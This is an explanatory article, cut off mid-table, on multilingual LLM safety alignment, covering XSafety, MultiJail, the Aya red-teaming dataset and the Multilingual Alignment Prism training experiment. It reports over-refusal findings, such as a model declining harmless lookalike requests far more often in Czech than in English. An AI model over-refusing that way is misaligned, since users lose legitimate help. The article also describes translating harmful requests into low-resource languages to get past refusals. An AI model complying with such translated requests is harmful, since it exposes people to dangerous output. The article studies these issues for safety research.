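# Multilingual safety alignment: the Multilingual Alignment Prism and related research

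## Why safety training has centred on English

Multilingual safety alignment is the effort to make a language model handle harmful requests equally well in every language. Most of the training that teaches models to refuse such requests is in English, and the refusals only partly carry over to other languages. People who use a model in Hindi or Hausa therefore get weaker protection. The gap is also a security problem for everyone else, because anyone with a translation tool can translate a harmful request into a language in which the model is more likely to answer it.

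Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. In the second stage, developers train it on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions. Safety alignment is the part of this stage that trains the model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to score responses as those people would, and developers train the main model to produce responses that score highly. Testers check whether the training has worked by red-teaming, which means writing requests (red-teaming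 prompts) designed to draw out harmful output.

A model that refused every request would pass any red-teaming test but be useless, so *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe model as one that avoids harmful output while remaining useful. Tests that count only harmful answers miss over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (for example, when a programmer asks how to kill a process).

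This training teaches the model to refuse through examples, not through a general rule that certain things are forbidden in every language. Whether a refusal learned in English extends to Bengali depends on how similarly the model processes an English request and its Bengali translation. If the model represents the two similarly enough, the refusal carries over, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Otherwise, the model may process the Bengali well enough to answer the request without triggering the refusal.

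### High-resource and low-resource languages

A language is high-resource for a model if the model's training data contain a lot of text in it, and low-resource if they contain little. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, lists the pretraining shares for several models in an appendix. English made up 92.65% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, compared with 1.82% for French, 0.10% for Chinese, 0.01% for Hindi and less than 0.01% for Bengali. Meta's Llama 2 was similar, with 89.70% English and 0.13% Chinese. These are older models, and some of the figures are approximate. OpenAI had not published the mix for ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 as a reference point, and their figure of 70% English for Google's PaLM-2 is a rough estimate.

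Hindi and Bengali have hundreds of millions of speakers between them. A widely spoken language can still be low-resource for a model, because the amount of digital text depends much less on the number of speakers than on who has had computers, institutions and research money. According to Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance*, Irish, with 0.2 million speakers, has 5,235 research papers per million speakers, while Hausa, with 70 million, has 1.5. That is about a thousand papers on Irish and about a hundred on Hausa.

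Researchers do not all apply labels such as "high-resource" and "low-resource" in the same way. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) rates Hindi as high-resource and Bengali as mid-resource, following a taxonomy based on the data that exist for a language anywhere rather than in one model's training mix. The XSafety appendix shows both as nearly absent from such a mix. Urdu is mid-resource in *Aya Dataset* and low-resource in other work. A paper's findings about "low-resource languages" are therefore about the particular languages it lists under that label.

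### Two explanations of the gap

The simpler explanation is that models see too few safety examples in most languages. Instruction data in general are heavily English. In Singh and colleagues' comparison of well-known collections, Alpaca and P3 are entirely English, and the data used to fine-tune Llama 2 are 90% English. Safety data are even harder to obtain because someone has to write harmful requests and judge the answers in each language. Translating English data is a shortcut, but *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) points out that translation introduces errors and loses nuances. The shortage also tends to perpetuate itself. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers increasingly use existing models to generate training data and judge other models' output, and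 both work best in the languages those models already handle well.

The other explanation is that the problem begins in pretraining. A model pretrained on very little Igbo text handles Igbo poorly, so safety examples in Igbo have little to build on. Developers can fix a shortage of safety examples fairly cheaply by collecting or translating more, but fixing a shortage of pretraining text means returning to the most expensive stage of training.

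Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to separate the two. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose weights are public, so they could test it before and after safety training. They gave it the same malicious prompts in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). GPT-4 labelled each response as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The harmful rate below is the percentage of responses labelled harmful, excluding irrelevant ones.

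| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| After SFT on translated safety data | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| After RLHF on translated safety data | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's own safety-trained chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful across languages. A gap opened afterwards because the training worked much better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues had translated the same safety data into every language, so a shortage of safety examples cannot be the reason. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help either. The reward model gives a clue to what went wrong with RLHF. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource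 ones, which is no better than chance, so the main model was training on noise in those languages.

They conclude from this that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, though in the body of the paper they say only that the problem "possibly" originates there. The caution is warranted, since the argument works mostly by elimination. Their one direct test was to repeat the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not change, though the extra pretraining may have been too little. The elimination also doesn't rule out differences in data quality. The safety data were balanced in quantity, but machine translation is probably a good deal worse into Kamba than into Spanish, so the examples in low-resource languages may have been worse. The near-equality at the start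 also rests on a minority of responses, since the untrained model gave a relevant answer only 33.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones.

In the last row of the table, Meta's own training cut the harmful rate in the low-resource languages by 23 points, far more than Shen and colleagues achieved with data in those languages. Meta did not disclose the languages of its safety data, but if it resembled the rest of its fine-tuning data, it was mostly English. So some of what a model learns in English does carry over to other languages, and a large, well-made training run may do more for Hausa than a small one on translated data.

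The experiment does establish that adding translated safety data was not enough for this model. Pretraining is still the likelier main cause. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and report that most of them trace the problem to uneven pretraining. They also describe newer work in which refusal seems to depend on internal features that languages partly share. If that holds up, later training could help more than Shen and colleagues' results suggest.

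### What researchers and developers have covered

Research has been as skewed towards English as the data. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They found nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and labelled them by hand for topic and languages. They then excluded the 28% unrelated to the safety of language models, leaving a little under 220 in the yearly counts.

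Yong and colleagues found 6 papers from 2020 that studied only English and 1 that covered any other language. In 2024 the figures were 118 and 35, a roughly twentyfold increase in the total. They describe a widening gap, and in absolute numbers the English-only lead did grow, from 5 papers to 83. But the share of papers covering another language hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, going from about a quarter to just under a quarter.

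Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appear only as one entry in a large comparison. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper that covers around 30 languages, which leaves little room to examine what is particular to Afrikaans. English is so much the default that half of the English-only papers never mention which language they study, while all the other papers name their languages.

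The survey leaves out preprints and the big machine-learning conferences. Yong and colleagues chose their venues because they believed them to be the most linguistically diverse, so including the machine-learning conferences would probably make English look more dominant. The keyword search might overstate English's dominance, since it misses papers on hate speech or toxic language that never use the word "safety".

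Few developers report multilingual safety work. In the first half of 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between responses, and found 24 with a published technical report. Twenty of these models support a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports describe multilingual safety training and red-teaming. The true number may be higher, since some companies may do this work without reporting it. Even when companies do report it, the work can leave out languages in which their models are later used. Meta published red-teaming results for Llama 3 in eight languages, six of them high-resource, and other developers have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not among the eight.

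### XSafety, Aya and the Prism

In 2023 researchers found that models trained to refuse harmful requests in English might comply with the same requests in a low-resource language. Wang and colleagues released XSafety that year to compare how models respond to the same requests in ten languages.

Another effort, Aya, was already under way at Cohere For AI (since renamed Cohere Labs), the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere. Named after the word for "fern" in the Ghanaian language Twi, Aya began in January 2023 among members of the lab's open science community, who wanted language models to work in the languages of their own regions. Over about a year, 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries signed up on a purpose-built website to write questions and answers in languages they spoke fluently, or to correct existing ones. Most were under 35, and few needed any background in AI. "Language ambassadors"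 recruited and supported them. In February 2024, the project published the resulting 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

Despite that scale, many languages had few contributors. Singh and colleagues report a median of 15 per language, and in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. One volunteer wrote all the Zulu data. Burmese started with a group of 35, who withdrew when civil war broke out. A model trained on such data can learn about a language largely from what a few people chose to write.

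Aya focused first on usefulness, and its volunteers wrote ordinary questions rather than harmful ones. Cohere's researchers addressed safety when they built a model on the data, Aya 101, which they trained to imitate a teacher model's refusals in many languages. Peppin and colleagues report that human experts judged this to have cut harmful responses to adversarial prompts by 78–89%. For the Prism, which followed in June 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts from scratch and to mark which harms people anywhere would recognise and which require local knowledge.

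## Tests of the same requests in many languages

Most multilingual safety tests give a model the same harmful requests in different languages, such as English and Hindi, and compare its unsafe rate in each, meaning the percentage of its responses that a judge labels harmful. These tests assume that translation doesn't change what is being requested, and that a harmless response is a refusal rather than a sign that the model was confused.

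### XSafety

Wang and colleagues built XSafety in 2023. It has 2,800 prompts, 200 for each of 14 safety issues, and every prompt exists in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese and German. Seven issues are topics such as insults, crime and mental health. Six are "instruction attacks", where the phrasing of the request pushes the model towards an unsafe answer. The last, commonsense safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about physical dangers, such as whether antifreeze or a blanket is the unsafe way to keep warm.

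The commonsense questions come from an English dataset and everything else from a Chinese one. Wang and colleagues avoided the better-known test sets from OpenAI and Anthropic because developers might already have trained models on them. They ran the prompts through Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct the output in two rounds, with modification rates of 15.5% and then 3.4%. ChatGPT labelled each response safe or unsafe, except on the multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key. Because ChatGPT performed better in English, the team first machine-translated the responses into English.

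They tested four models of the time, including Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's first LLaMA. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 15.9 | 37.4 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3 | 18.7 | 29.9 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 Chat (no Arabic or Bengali) | 14.6 | 23.6 | 36.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 6.0 | 33.4 | 81.6 (Bengali) |

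Every model was less safe in every other language than in English. ChatGPT was much safer than PaLM-2 in English but only slightly safer in other languages, which suggests that only part of OpenAI's English safety work carried over. Vicuna's average combines unsafe rates between 9% and 12% in French, Chinese, Spanish and German with rates above 50% in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali.

Part of this gap comes from models misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT did worst on commonsense safety, where a model that misreads a Bengali question about antifreeze will pick the wrong option and count as unsafe, even though the question contains nothing to refuse.

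Wang and colleagues also tested a simple prompt that told ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the original language. On three of the issues in four languages, the average unsafe rate fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. It fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. The result suggests that ChatGPT had often learned a suitable refusal but that requests in other languages failed to trigger it. The result doesn't show whether ChatGPT also began to refuse harmless requests, and over-refusal can vary by language too. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo refused 10.3% of harmless lookalike requests in English and 47.9% in Czech.

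### Weaknesses of the design

Because most of the prompts were originally in Chinese, some made sense only in China, such as one about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Wang and colleagues removed these by hand and asked the translators to adapt the rest where a literal version would not be harmful in the target culture. This was a reasonable response to the charge of Chinese bias, and a test of identical requests more or less requires it. As a result, though, XSafety barely tests for local harms that take local knowledge to recognise.

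The judge also made mistakes, with 88.5% of its labels correct in a random sample of 1,400 cases. Unsafe rates were often between 10% and 20%, so that much error could create or hide a gap between English and the other languages. Wang and colleagues therefore had two people label 4,000 responses from ChatGPT and Llama 2. With the human labels, the gap for Llama 2 stayed at about 15 points. The gap for ChatGPT shrank from 8.4 points to 6.2, because the judge was more accurate on English responses (94.8%) than on the others and wrongly flagged more of the others as unsafe.

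This check covered only eight languages. It left out Arabic and Bengali, so the worst figures in the table were not compared with human labels of this kind. Wang and colleagues chose the two annotators for their English, and the annotators presumably read translations too. Replacing the judge would not have helped at the time, because Claude 3 and Gemini labelled 85.1% and 44.8% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe, while people labelled 7.7% unsafe.

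Yong and colleagues object to ranking models by their average across languages. They recalculated the XSafety results as harmlessness scores (100 minus the unsafe rate) and also reported each model's score in its worst language. ChatGPT has the higher average, 85.6 against PaLM-2's 82.2, but PaLM-2 has the higher worst-language score, 70.1 against 62.6. The safer model therefore depends on the user's language. In 2023, ChatGPT would have been slightly safer for a Russian speaker, and PaLM-2 much safer for a Bengali speaker.

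### Models that do worse in English

Yong and colleagues (2025) found that few developers reported any multilingual safety testing, so most of the evidence on newer models comes from outside researchers. Some of it suggests that the safety gap between English and other languages has become small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a set four times as large in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores on both. For the other 12, the mean drop from the English set to the multilingual one was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because English makes up a quarter of the larger set, the average drop across the other three languages must be about a third larger. The perfect scores don't show how those two models would do on harder prompts.

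In a much larger test, the gap was often reversed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, to test 61 configurations of closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Each configuration was a model with its output randomness set to a particular level. Each answered every prompt ten times in each language, for 1.9 million responses in total. Unsafe rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

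As expected, many GPT configurations were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations tested were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The 61 configurations come from only 16 underlying models, so the 22 reversals are far from independent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of XSafety and again found 22 reversals, among 53 configurations. They take this as evidence that the effect is not limited to one benchmark or to Grok. That seems right, but the list of reversals gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok ones. Whether a given model does worse in English evidently depends a good deal on the prompts.

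Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. The MultiJail prompts may work better in English because English speakers wrote them, but the researchers consider this unlikely, since XSafety has different origins and gave a similar count. Companies may also differ in how they balance helpfulness against safety in each language.

### Why losses and reversals can both be real

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The study tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had handled safely in English, the mean share that drew an unsafe response in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

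The two studies measure different things. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests in English and 20 in Bengali, and that 10 of those 20 are requests it refused in English. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the model is safer in Bengali. By Migone's, it has lost 10 of its 70 English refusals, or 14%. Migone counts only requests the model refused in English, so the measure can't show that a model is less safe in English than in another language. It is suited to showing how much of the protection seen in English tests disappears in another language.

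It is also biased upward, because models do not respond the same way every time. If a model refuses a request in nine tries out of ten, a single English test will usually count as a success, and a second English test will sometimes count as a "loss". Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by trying each prompt ten times. They also tested different languages. Their low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, whereas Migone's 78 probably include many for which models have far less text.

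Migone warns against using the figures to rank models. Nine of the ten models changed rank when the study applied three different ways of conditioning on English safety to the same responses. Welo Data (2025), which sells multilingual training data, announced a study of the same size in November 2025, and its *Global Security Blind Spots* has the same main title as Migone's study. The company has a commercial interest in the gap being large. The models are probably at least a year old by now.

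Mistranslation complicates both studies because it can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. In one MultiJail prompt, a request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as a request about warming one. A response that explains how to warm a car is harmless, but a judge comparing it with the original request may label it unsafe. If the translation is gibberish, the model may reply with something irrelevant and be counted as safe.

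To estimate how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which separates the ability of the person taking an exam from the difficulty of each question. Here the models take the exam and the prompts are the questions. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

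where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's general safety $\theta_j$, plus an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for that model in that language. The second is the prompt's difficulty in English $\beta_i$, plus the extra difficulty of the language as a whole $\gamma_L$, plus $\tau_{iL}$, which is whatever difficulty is left over for this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A bad translation of a single prompt should show up in $\tau$.

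Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. It mattered more at the extremes, where six of the prompts with the largest values were severely mistranslated. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found notable problems or worse in 11% of them, even though MultiJail is supposed to be the work of native translators. Of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, 12 were judged to involve something culturally foreign or a request that sounded less threatening in the translated language.

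So for MultiJail, mistranslation distorts the results for individual prompts more than the overall results. This is less reassuring for 78 low-resource languages, where good translators and translation software are both scarce. Migone found that risk was concentrated in certain language families, which ranked in broadly the same order across models, but could not separate this ranking from the breakdown of translations in those languages. Differences in how models followed the pattern remained after every control.

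### Refusal or confusion

A model may give a harmless response because it recognised a harmful request and declined it, or because it did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for misunderstanding in Grok, whose good results in Bengali looked suspicious. They attributed only 2.2% of its responses to incomprehension, and correcting for these changed its unsafe rate by less than a percentage point.

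Results differed for other models and languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled the responses for both harm and comprehension. In Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers than in English. Where comprehension was low, much of the remaining safety came from models failing to engage with the request. Comprehension was the main obstacle in Yoruba. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in models that can call outside tools. When the small model Qwen-2.5-3B did not call a tool in response to a harmful request in Lao, only 22.2% of its replies were refusals, and the rest were misunderstandings or remarks about the language.

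This kind of safety is probably temporary. If a model produces no harmful answers in Yoruba because it can barely read Yoruba, improving its Yoruba without further safety training could make it more dangerous.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines models' refusals and internal activity across 23 languages. The models refused harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages, while they continued to answer harmless ones. Their internal activity still distinguished the two kinds of request. Given one of each at random, a detector reading that activity would score the harmful one higher more than 85% of the time in most languages, compared with 50% by chance. In these cases, the models apparently represent the request as harmful but still fail to refuse it.

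### Prompts adapted to each place

All these tests begin with requests written for one culture and translated for others. The Aya red-teaming dataset avoids this because native speakers wrote its prompts. Two later projects fall between these approaches.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, made two versions of each prompt in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal translation for the first version, and for the second they rewrote the request the way someone in their community would put it. Comparing the two versions in the dataset, LoDNA, can show whether localisation itself makes a difference.

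The researchers measured the internal activity of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters instead of counting unsafe answers, because they considered model judges too unreliable in these languages. They averaged a model's activity over harmful English prompts and subtracted its average over safe ones, which gives a "refusal direction". They then repeated this with prompts in other languages, such as Hausa, and measured how much of the English direction reappeared. The literal prompts recovered less than 10% of it in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%.

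Localisation had comparatively little effect. The localised prompts recovered less of the signal than the literal ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by much more than 3 points. For these models, the main loss comes from translating the request out of English rather than from adding cultural detail. This is consistent with the 23-language study if the models encode harmfulness in these languages but that encoding is poorly connected to refusal. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The models often produced repetitive or corrupted text, particularly in Amharic, which may partly explain a weak refusal signal.

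Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, counted unsafe answers to prompts for ten countries, using one language for each. Half of the harm types are the same for every country and half are specific to the country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. Models drafted the prompts, and two native speakers per country made the final selection. The table shows the unsafe rates, in per cent, of six of the ten leading models tested.

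| Model | United States | Average of ten countries | Worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 9.1 (UAE) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 21.1 (UAE) |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 30.6 | 48.2 (Spain) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 43.4 | 78.4 (UAE) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 47.1 | 63.8 (UAE) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 (Japan) |

These rates are so high because Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had already succeeded against other models, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. The choice of those other models may also have favoured some of the ten over others. Even so, rates differ widely within a row. Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times as likely to give an unsafe answer in the UAE as in the United States. Grok 4.20 did far better in American English than anywhere else, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for earlier Grok models. GPT-5.4 did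 better in Türkiye (33.8%) than in the United States.

It is unclear how much of this is due to language. The prompts differ between countries and each country is tested in only one language, so a high rate in the UAE could come from weaker safety training in Arabic or from harder prompts about the UAE. Choi and colleagues suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

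The second half of their benchmark uses harmless, ordinary tasks that contain a cultural mistake, such as choosing chrysanthemums, which are associated with death in France, as a thank-you gift there. The leading models pointed out the problem in 69.5% of the American cases but only 37.7% of the Indian ones. Often they had the knowledge but didn't use it. Average recognition across all ten countries was 83.2% when a short question raised the same sensitivities directly, compared with 49.9% when they were embedded in a longer task.

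Models built for a particular country did not do better. Choi and colleagues tested 27 of them, and most detected fewer than 15% of the cultural problems. Seven gave unsafe replies to fewer than 35% of the harmful prompts, but four of these gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than they refused.

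## The Multilingual Alignment Prism: native speakers' prompts and a training experiment

Aakanksha and colleagues built the Aya red-teaming dataset for the Prism. It has 7,419 prompts written by native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino, with roughly 800 to 1,000 per language. The researchers also used some of the prompts to train a model.

Each annotator wrote prompts around a list of nine harm categories, recorded the dialect, and translated the prompts into English without using Google Translate. The categories are bullying, discrimination, graphic material, unfair representation or allocation of resources, hate speech, non-consensual sexual content, profanity, self-harm and violence. The list omits fraud, hacking, disinformation and privacy, which all appear in the taxonomy compiled from a review of 43 studies in *Safety of Large Language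 Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026).

### Global and local harm

Annotators also labelled each prompt as a global harm (66% of prompts) or a local harm (34%). Aakanksha and colleagues define a global harm as one that people recognise across cultures, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. A local harm is one that people can fully understand only with some knowledge of a culture or its history. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the education system has left out, so answering the question as posed would mean justifying a real exclusion.

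The annotators marked on a form whether each prompt was harmful only in specific cultures or languages, or universally harmful, which is a slightly different question from the one in the definition. Denying an ethnic group schooling is wrong anywhere, so an annotator could reasonably have marked the Badjao prompt as universal, even though recognising the harm takes local knowledge.

The guidelines also count quite different things as "local". One example is a question about the best way to consume marijuana, which is local because many countries allow it. Another is calling a baby a "little monkey", which is affectionate in some languages and very offensive in Persian. For the marijuana question, a model needs information about the law where the user lives, and the language of the prompt may not show where that is. It needs vocabulary for the Persian example and some social history for the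 Badjao one. There is no obvious reason why training on one of these should help with the others.

Annotators evidently found the label difficult, as the guidelines include a warning about "many submissions with incorrect responses" to this question. The share of prompts labeled local ranges from 19% in Arabic to 42% in English, 45% in French and 49% in Filipino. Different annotators probably drew the line in different places, since harms in English are unlikely to depend on culture more than twice as often as harms in Arabic. The researchers don't report how often two annotators agreed. The label now affects other people's tests too, because PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, can filter the dataset by language, category and global or local scope.

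### Building the training data

Of the 43 studies in this field that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, only 11, including the Prism, went beyond testing and proposed a way to reduce harm.

The human-written prompts were too few for training, so Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 of them per language as "seeds", 50 global and 50 local, and had Command R+, a large Cohere model, rephrase them into new prompts. Command R+ and the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, Cohere's family of multilingual models, then each responded to every prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better response. This produced 5,457 safety examples, about nine for every seed.

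Training on harmful prompts alone would probably make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers also built a general-purpose set. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English collection of paired responses, and again had Command R+ write an alternative response and GPT-4 choose between the two. They then compared three mixtures:

- 0% safety: 60,000 general-purpose examples
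- 15% safety: all 5,457 safety examples and 30,000 general-purpose ones
- 100% safety: the 5,457 safety examples alone

The 15% mixture is closest to what a developer would use, and the main results come from it. The mixtures differ in size as well as in proportion, so comparing them can't show the effect of the proportion alone.

The Multilingual Alignment Prism trained an older checkpoint (a saved version) of the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23. The training used the six languages that Aya 23 and the dataset have in common, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. Aya 23 already handled all six, so the experiment includes no low-resource language and can't show whether the method would work in Hausa or Igbo, where Shen and colleagues had found that safety training did little.

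### Two ways to learn from a preferred response

SFT uses only the response that GPT-4 preferred. For a prompt $x$ and a preferred response $y_+$, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that response. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely.

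Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the rejected response, $y_-$. For either response $y$, let

$$r(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began, so this logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become since then. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_+) - \beta\,r(y_-)\big)$$

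The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly those changes count. As before, $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability.

At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log(0.5)$, or 0.693. Suppose after some training the logarithm is +2 for the preferred response, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and −1 for the rejected one, which makes it about 0.37 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the Prism, the expression in brackets is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.574, the loss is now 0.554.

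The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Values of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, even though the preferred response would be less likely than at the start. DPO teaches a model which of two responses is better without ensuring that it will produce the better one, which may be one reason to run SFT first. The researchers tried DPO both directly on the base model and after SFT. They also ran SFT on responses picked at random from each pair, to see how much GPT-4's choice mattered.

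### Results for the 15% mixture

The harmful rates below come from English prompts that the researchers machine-translated into the other five languages, so that the requests were the same in every language. GPT-4 labelled the responses. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 rated the trained model's response better than the base model's. The translation scores are spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better).

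| Model | Harmful responses (%) | Win rate (%) | Translation from English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.3 | – | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| SFT, random responses | 21.0 | 58.8 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| SFT | 13.6 | 67.4 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| DPO without SFT | 22.4 | 48.0 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| DPO after SFT | 14.2 | 71.0 | 25.7 | 29.5 |

SFT cut harmful responses by 56.6%, DPO after SFT by 54.7%, and DPO without SFT by only about 29%. It won 48.0% of its comparisons with the base model and lost 39.2%, and the rest were ties.

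Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that DPO after SFT offers the best balance of safety and usefulness, but the evidence for preferring it to plain SFT is weak. SFT was slightly safer, and most of DPO's 3.6-point lead in win rate came from turning ties into wins. The base model won almost as many comparisons against the DPO model (26.1%) as against the SFT model (27.0%). DPO after SFT also lost about a fifth of the base model's translation score in each direction, more than any other method. The researchers attribute the losses to a lack of translation examples in the training data. That is plausible, but losses of this size are hard to square with the "minimal degradation in general performance" claimed in the abstract.

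They also argue that a model can be made safer without becoming less useful. This would be an advance on Cohere's own Aya 101. Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Translating Safety* that safety training lowered the general quality of that model's output. But about 85% of the training mixture was general-purpose data that GPT-4 had helped select, and GPT-4 then judged the win rates. The win rates might well have risen just as much, or more, without any safety examples. A comparison with the 0% mixture would show whether they did, but the researchers give win rates only for the 15% mixture.

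The model's safety improved most in English, even though the training examples covered all six languages. Before training, its rate of harmful responses was highest in English, at 37.2%, and lowest in Hindi, at 26.9%. After SFT and DPO, the rate was lowest in English, at 11.6%, and highest in French, at 18.4%. Translation errors may have made the base model look safer outside English, but the prompts were the same before and after training, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Shen and colleagues had seen something similar in Llama 2, where the gap between languages appeared only with safety training.

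The languages ranked differently on the native speakers' own prompts. Harm fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, which is less than the cut of at least 37% that the researchers claim across languages. They suggest that the training may help most in languages that the base model had seen less of. The results on the translated prompts don't support this, because DPO after SFT cut harm there by about 43% in Hindi and 42% in French, compared with 69% in English.

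The method reduced total harm in French but increased local harm, and the researchers have no explanation for the increase. This result illustrates why Yong and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Prism, object to relying on averages.

### Training on one kind of harm

To see whether global and local harms need separate treatment, Aakanksha and colleagues trained models on global examples only, local examples only, or both. They tested each model on the native speakers' prompts. The table shows the percentage reduction in harmful responses compared with the base model.

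| Method and type of harm tested | Trained on global only | Trained on local only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, global harm | 64.8 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| SFT, local harm | 56.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| DPO after SFT, global harm | 66.2 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| DPO after SFT, local harm | 59.3 | 71.1 | 59.7 |

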